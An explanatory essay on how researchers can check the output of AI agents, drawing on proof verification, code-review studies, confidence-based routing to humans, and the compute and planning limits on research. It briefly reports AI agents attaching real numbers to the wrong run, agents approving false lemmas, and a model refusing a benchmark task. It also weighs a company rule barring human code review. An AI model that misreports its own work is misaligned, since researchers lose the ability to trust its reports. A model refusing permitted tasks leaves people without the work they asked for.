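OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof needed still more human judgment. It claims that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five experts examined the proof before release. On November 3, 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal proof.

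By November 25 they had finished assessing that first submission. A computer could settle whether the proof was valid, Douglas and colleagues wrote, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

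Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee dealt with the Lean version first and left the 1,147 written pages for later. The checker therefore saved a great deal of reading. But the remaining work needed people who knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to be, and far fewer people know that than can follow a proof step by step.

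AI may also help review whether the statements in a Lean project match the intended mathematics, though a person still has to decide what was intended. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of review.

Most research results aren't theorems that an agent could prove. An agent could in principle prove that the researcher's data loader returns every file in a folder exactly once, which would rule out Monday's bug. But it couldn't prove that the folder contains the right files, or that removing a component lowers a score, because those are facts about the data and the experiment.

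### How useful are AI reviewers?

For ordinary code, the usual substitute for human review is an AI reviewer, which reads a proposed change and posts comments on it. Its *precision* is the share of its comments that point to real problems, so a reviewer with low precision wastes the reader's time. Its *recall* is the share of real problems that it finds, and when recall is low, errors get through.

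Independent studies mostly measure what happens to the pull requests. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) used AIDev, a collection of pull requests from AI agents. The table covers 2,456 of them that had review comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
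| AI tools only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More AI tools than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than AI tools | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The gap between 45.2% and 68.4% doesn't show that AI reviewers made worse judgments. None of the AI tools in the study approved or rejected anything on its own, so someone still had to decide whether to merge. Pull requests with no human reviewer may be the ones nobody wanted.

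Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier large-scale analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human review comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments. These rates are an imperfect measure of how many comments were correct, since developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Chowdhury and Ferdous also examined 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments concerned serious matters such as crashes, security or design. They identified these comments largely by keyword search and didn't do the same for merged pull requests, so the result can't show that noisy comments caused the closures.

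*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. In projects that adopted AI agents as reviewers, the agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

Companies that sell these tools report more positive results. Chowdhury and Ferdous quote a 2025 report by Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, in which 81% of users saw quality improve and 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. The 80% figure could mean that the AI had dealt with every problem, or that people had stopped looking. Human review became less common at He's company as AI review spread.

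Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and keeping up with the load more easily, though some of their interviewees trusted it to clear up small defects. Wrong comments could be part of the reason. Suppose an AI reviewer makes five comments on each result, only one is right, and the researcher needs two minutes to judge each comment. She spends ten minutes finding one problem, when her whole review used to take fifteen.

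Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through AI review before they submit a change. A researcher could have the agent that wrote the code answer the AI reviewer's comments, so that she sees only the revised version. She would have to trust the agent to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

AI reviewers may be more useful for reading what people skip. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record often contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it. They estimated that independent reviewers reading this evidence would have caught most of the errors, though nobody added such reviewers to the runs to test this.

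### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Adding AI reviewers works well only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of every 100 results are wrong, each AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors it can notice, and no reviewer rejects a correct result. In the table's middle column, the reviewers can notice any error and miss different ones at random. In the last column, half of the errors rest on a misconception that all the reviewers share, so none of them notices those errors.

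| AI reviews per result | Accepted results that are wrong, no shared misconceptions | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 11.4% |

With shared misconceptions, the second and third reviews achieve very little. They may even do harm, because three approvals look more convincing than one.

Chowdhury and Ferdous note that AI reviewers often check code written by a model from the same provider, and that this raises concerns about bias. They don't measure how many errors the two share. In Lee's research benchmark, a second company's model passed twice as many papers as the first judge had. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which model was right.

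The Fermat project offers a few anecdotes to the contrary. Claude agents reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found the counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening an agent approved another faulty statement, and rechecked its reasoning only after another agent objected. Agents running on the same model can evidently catch each other's mistakes, especially when one calculates and the other argues.

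Lean also checked those agents' proofs. If every reviewer had approved a false lemma, the agents would still have been unable to prove it, and somebody would eventually have asked why. A data loader has no equivalent check. If the writer and the reviewer both wrongly assume that file names are unique, the code can run for months before anyone notices the error.

A second reviewer is most valuable when it works differently from the first. For example, it could recalculate a score from the raw predictions without seeing the original script. Using a model from another company may also help, though models from different companies can still learn the same bad coding practices from the same public code.

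### Spending less time on each result

A researcher can also keep the final decision and make each review quicker. The oldest advice for doing this is to ask for smaller changes. If a 600-line pull request is split into three, she still has the same number of lines to read, but she can finish one part while she remembers what it is for, and reject one part without rereading the others.

Prove2Me takes this to an extreme by giving each theorem its own entry, with the statement and proof in separate files. Agents could check a statement on its own and reuse it once they had proved it. Checking each piece separately doesn't guarantee that the whole is correct, so Anthropic rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project before relying on the result.

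Small pieces also encourage duplication. By Claude's assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The equivalent in a research codebase would be five agents each writing a slightly different scoring function. The researcher would have to check all five and couldn't safely compare their scores.

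Agents can also hand over evidence with each result. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) gives its agents a template for a report at the end of every session. For each theorem, the agent lists:

- the original statement and where it came from
- the Lean statement, with a translation back into plain language
- whether the code compiled, and which axioms it used
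- any steps still unproved, and why

The translation back lets the reader compare two English sentences instead of deciphering Lean. But the agent writes that translation itself, so a misreading could appear in both versions. The instructions also define an openly reported gap as the correct outcome when agents can't find an honest proof.

For the researcher's ablation, a similar report could list the differences between the two configurations, the number of steps each run completed, and the runs the agent left out. Software should fill in as much of this as possible from the logs. Otherwise she is relying on the agent's account of its own work, and agents often attach real numbers to the wrong run.

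She can also focus on the code where an error would do the most harm, which usually means checking the data loader before the plots. Newman's respondents rated organizational support for review, and moving work back to authors and tools, as the most helpful strategies. Interviewees thought that focusing on the most important concerns would also help.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

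If an agent could identify the cases where it was likely to be wrong, people would need to review only those. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system that works roughly this way. FormaTheoria, developed largely at Tsinghua University, translates old mathematical papers into Lean and pauses to hand doubtful content to a person. By August 2026 it had produced more than 994,000 lines of code and resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts.

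How much review this saves depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and a percentage confidence. Answers with confidence below a threshold went to a clinician, and the rest went through without review.

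Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. To qualify, the combination of AI and clinician had to reach 76% accuracy with statistical confidence. They assumed that reviewed cases would come out right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review them.

| System | Accuracy alone | Confidence ranking | Sent to a person | Estimated accuracy with review | Qualified |
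|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | Yes |

The confidence ranking score is the chance that a system gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence predicted its errors less well.

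Accuracy with review combines the two groups of cases. If a share c goes through unreviewed, a share a of those is right, and people are right on 90% of the others, the total is

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9

For Sonnet 5, c is 0.704 and the total is 0.856, so about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right. Sending the same number of cases to people at random would have lowered overall accuracy from 85.6% to roughly 78%. For GPT-5.4, random selection would have lowered it from 82.8% to about 80%, so using the model's confidence to choose cases helped much less.

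In the researcher's earlier example, an agent works for 60 minutes, briefing takes 5 and a full review takes 15. If she fully reviews 29.6% of results, the lower of the two rates above, and accepts the rest unread, her average interaction time is 9.4 minutes and she can keep about seven agents busy. At the higher rate, 39.2%, the average is 10.9 minutes and she can keep six or seven busy. If she fully reviewed every result, she could keep only four busy.

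The last two rows of the table show that results at a single target can be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus was best at ranking its own answers but needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, because it had no usable threshold close to the target and overshot it. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and met the target only by sending every answer to a person.

These results are also far from the standard a researcher might want. Reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time, so no system could do better than 90% overall. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to people, in large part because the method added five points to each target to allow for chance. Real reviewers could also do worse than 90% on doubtful cases, which are probably harder than average. GPT-5.4 would have stopped qualifying if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time,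 and Sonnet 5 if they were right less than 67.7% of the time.

Setting thresholds is harder in research because there is no ready set of correct answers. Chatrath and colleagues could set theirs because they had the correct answers for several hundred similar cases. A researcher could collect comparable answers for routine jobs such as checking configurations, but hardly for a new kind of experiment. She would also miss confident errors, which people easily make too, as participants in Dissanayake's experiment showed.

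### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some software companies have already decided that machines should do the checking. Newman and colleagues describe agent-driven "factories" at OpenAI and StrongDM that develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that someone takes responsibility.

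There is a reasonable case for StrongDM's rule. When people have too much to read, they may approve code without properly checking it, so a required review adds delay and a false sense of safety. Banning review also stops people from excusing a weak test by assuming a reviewer will catch the problem. Finally, the formula above implies that review lowers accuracy whenever people are right less often than the agent on the cases they review, which could happen as agents improve.

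The argument against machine checking is that automated checks cover only what somebody thought to check. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Someone also has to answer for a security hole or a false result, even if agents review more accurately than people do.

A team could settle part of the dispute for its own work by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted results. If 60 checks found no errors, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty accepted results was wrong. This assumes that the checks catch every error, and the estimate would hold only for the same agents doing the same kind of task. Sixty thorough checks could take a lone researcher months for reproduced baselines, but might take a couple of days for small analysis scripts.

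Lean checks the correctness of every proof in the Mathlib library, but people still review the contributions, and by mid-2026 more than 2,600 pull requests were open. Mathlib's rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. The Fermat proof isn't in a form that Mathlib would accept. Much of it is unreadable as mathematics, and moving it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of its proof files.

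Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, called the result an extraordinary achievement but also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can skip all 13 million lines, but Mathlib's reviewers have to maintain what they accept, and other people have to build on it.

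The same researcher can be in both positions on the same day. If she plans to delete a plotting script this afternoon, she can reasonably follow StrongDM's rule and look only at the plot. Her data loader will feed every experiment for the next year, and she will have to explain in her paper what it did, so Debian's rule suits it better.

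## When is something other than review the limit?

In some weeks, reviewing faster would not help the researcher. Her models may still be training, she may be waiting for a colleague's dataset, or she may have run out of experiments worth doing. She can find the limit by estimating, for each constraint, how many more correct, accepted results she would get if she loosened only that one.

This test doesn't cleanly separate review from briefing, because both take up the researcher's time. In the earlier example, she spent 5 minutes briefing an agent and 15 reviewing its work, so she handled three results an hour. Cutting five minutes from her review would raise that to four, and so would eliminating the briefing. The limit is her total time, and review matters more only because it takes three quarters of it. Computers, other people and the supply of good ideas, however, can hold her up even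 when she has time to spare.

### Computing power and running time

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, had replaced each employee. One conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much thinking.

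Something close to a natural experiment on that prediction happened in August 2026, when OpenAI, for security reasons, restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the hardware, which suggests that they would already have been running more experiments if they had had more of it, though it doesn't show how much those experiments were worth.

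The best evidence against hardware being a hard limit comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

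The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here. A company with huge data centers is also a poor guide to a researcher who can train only one model at a time, because hardware will probably limit her long before reading time does.

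### Choosing which experiments to run

If hardware is the limit, choosing better experiments is as good as having more hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It split the work between a Researcher agent, which only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and a Coder agent, which wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics processor. The Coder was the same model in every run, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget of 40 processor-hours, and couldn't use AI to design their experiments.

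If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model gets a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, measured against the best human attempt on each task, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. It refused one of the benchmark's eight tasks, so its result covers the other seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

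Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, unlike many research questions. They also gave every participant the problem to solve. Choosing the problem is a separate skill, and models seem to be worse at it than researchers are. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time and models about 60%, while guessing would give 50%. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would turn out better.

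Agents also did poorly when they had to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could match the improvement from a training technique in a recent paper they hadn't seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

So an agent might save the researcher a good deal of machine time by planning the runs for her ablation, but she probably still has to decide whether that ablation is worth doing. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. (Plans are short, so this understates how much agents contribute to them.)

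### Briefing and steering

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remain involved and the overall process has not sped up significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the Decrypt news article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

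This figure covers steering, which means telling an agent what to do differently while it works, and contributing, which means doing part of the job. It doesn't measure review, and someone may also have reviewed the other 12% of changes before merging them. It also doesn't measure time, since a one-line hint would count the same as an hour of rewriting.

Steering can still take up much of the researcher's time. Suppose 88% of her tasks need one five-minute correction on top of the 20 minutes she already spends on each. Her average rises to 24.4 minutes, and she handles about 2.5 results an hour instead of three. Better agents or clearer briefs might recover that loss, but reading faster wouldn't.

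Agents need more steering on some jobs than on others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A researcher could leave agents to check training runs for long stretches, but she would often have to step in when they were coding for inference.

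The need for steering may also be falling quickly. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's faster releases.

### Two days with imaginary agents

METR used a role-playing game, set in February 2026, to find out what would hold its own staff back if agents became much better. One manager and two researchers spent two hours playing themselves, with their real priorities. They pretended to have agents that could complete tasks that take a human 200 hours with a 50% success rate, and 40-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. The best real agents at the time managed about 12 hours. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the technology of the time.

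Thomas Kwa ran the game and wrote it up. Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes, five for a meeting and ten for the work. The players entered their own actions and their agents' actions in a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour, and Kwa decided how well the agents did on anything hard to verify. They completed two simulated days.

Most people estimated that they had worked at three to five times their actual speed at the time, doing one or two weeks' work in two days. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic. Even if the estimates are right, the speedup is modest given that the agents could handle tasks 17 times as long. At the threefold estimate, each doubling of task length made people only about 31% faster.

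Kwa found that people spent all their time working out what the results meant when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and all their time checking the work when the task was near the limit of those abilities. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

Deciding what to do was also hard. Agents could carry out ideas almost as fast as people could describe them, so it made sense to try the best three at once, but that made the projects harder to keep organized. The players also had to save long, well-defined jobs for the night, when agents could do work unattended that would take a human perhaps 200 hours.

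Experiments and outside feedback didn't get any faster. Kwa illustrated this with a hypothetical future METR project that takes 42 days but involves only about eight hours of agent work. Reviews by METR's leadership and by an outside AI laboratory take 22 of those days. The researcher spends two days reading what the tested models did, so making that instant would only shorten the project to 40 days. Halving the laboratory's 14-day review would save a week.

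A researcher may still get as much done despite a long wait if she works on other projects in the meantime. In Kwa's sketch, the steps that need her take about nine of the 30 working days in six weeks. She could keep about three such projects going, and her own time would then be the limit again. Kwa expects people to run projects in parallel like this until switching between them becomes too inefficient.

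Agents may also remove some of the waiting. At OpenAI, attendance has dropped in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could also predict colleagues' comments on a draft or the results of a survey. He could then improve the draft before sending it to anyone.

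Cunningham spent the game writing down what he wanted and giving feedback on the results. He compared himself to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a research group. He thinks many principal investigators don't have time to follow detailed statistical or conceptual arguments, so their students and postdocs have little incentive to check them, and the group can produce superficial papers. He found this less worrying with agents, because "you can always have cheap verification".

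He is right about some kinds of checking. A professor can't ask a postdoc to redo an analysis ten times or trace every number in a draft to its source, but an agent will do it for a few dollars. This may not solve the professor's problem, though, which was not having time to understand the argument. The researcher would know an agent had checked the work but might not be able to judge whether the conclusion followed.

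The game is better evidence about where people expect to get stuck than about how fast they would work. Planning real projects hour by hour can expose a delay that nobody would mention in a survey. But the agents produced no real output, so the players couldn't find out how long it takes to read or which errors they would miss. They could switch tasks only every hour or so, so the game didn't show how much effort it takes to switch every few minutes. Two simulated days are also too short for a 14-day review to delay anyone, so the three-to-five-fold estimate probably leaves out the slowest steps.

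### Running out of tasks worth doing

AI can also speed up people's work more than it increases the work's value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

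METR's explanation is that AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken days by hand but doesn't matter much to her project. Suppose she used to finish ten worthwhile tasks a week and now finishes 30, but the extra 20 are worth only a quarter as much each. She works three times as fast but produces only 1.5 times the value. Quicker review would let her finish still more tasks, but only low-value ones. The gap between code written and software released could partly have the same cause.

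All these figures are people's own estimates, and they are probably too high. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The gap between speed and value may be more reliable than either number, since the same people answered both questions, but value is harder to estimate than speed.

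Kwa makes a separate argument based on Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, including review, and every project needs both in equal measure. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would only double the number of projects she finishes and the amount of code she produces. If code output rose eightfold instead, either people can partly make up for a shortage of other work with more code, or they are writing a lot of code that their projects don't need.

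Kwa's model, which METR (2026) published, allows for a range of possibilities. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast while extra code adds little, or it may have sped up less while extra code is worth more. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The model also treats everything except coding as one activity, so it can't distinguish a shortage of review time from a shortage of ideas.

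### Where researchers' hours go

Measuring how researchers divide their time between briefing agents, waiting for them and checking their work would settle this directly, but there is very little public evidence. METR surveyed people about how they allocate their working time and how they review what AI does, but didn't have the capacity to analyze those answers. Coding logs show when someone paused, but not whether they were reading or taking a break.

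*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how researchers spend their time, and suggests that outside groups build software for this. It also notes that nobody knows how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. In a November update, OpenAI included a section on how its researchers allocate their time, but one company with an unusually large amount of hardware can't represent researchers in general. For now, the claim that review takes up most of a researcher's time is based on interviews, role-play and examples with invented numbers.

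### A three-day training run and forty short scripts

A researcher can work out the limit for a particular job, though, and two hypothetical jobs give opposite answers. In the first, she wants to compare 12 versions of a model. Each takes three days to train, and she has hardware for two at a time. She spends half an hour briefing an agent on each run and an hour checking the result. She plans all the runs in advance, so the next one starts as soon as hardware is free.

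In the second, she needs 40 short analysis scripts. An agent writes each one in six minutes, and it runs in seconds. She spends two minutes briefing the agent on each script and ten reviewing it. The fan-out formula gives 1.5, so two agents are enough to keep her busy all day.

| Change | Training study | Forty scripts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 days | 8 hours |
| Twice as many agents | 18 days | 8 hours |
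| Twice as much hardware | 9 days | 8 hours |
| Briefing takes half as long | 18 days | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| Review takes half as long | 18 days | 4 hours 40 minutes |

(The times for the training study leave out the hour or two she spends checking the last pair of runs.)

Hardware is the limit on the training study, which needs only 18 hours of her time in 18 days. If she could give it 30 hours a week, she could brief and check 20 runs in that time, and her time would become the limit once she had hardware for about nine runs at once. More hardware helps only if the runs don't depend on one another. If she has to see three results before choosing the next three, the study has four stages and takes at least 12 days. She could start some runs before knowing whether she needs them, as Kwa suggests, but that uses more hardware.

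More careful review might shorten the training study, even though faster review doesn't. Suppose a fifth of the configurations contain a mistake that ruins the run. She then needs 15 runs on average to get 12 good ones, which takes 22.5 days. If she spends 15 minutes checking each configuration before launch, and catches half the mistakes in time to fix them, she needs about 13.3 runs. The checking takes a little over three hours in total, and the training takes 20 days, two and a half fewer than before.

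Review is the limit for the scripts. A shared test that halves her reading time would save her 3 hours and 20 minutes, but choosing which scripts to do could save more. If only ten of the 40 could change anything in her paper, dropping the other 30 would save six hours.

She would probably work on the scripts while the models train. The study takes about an hour of her day, and the scripts can fill the rest. Faster review would then let her get through more scripts each day, but the training study would still finish on day 18.
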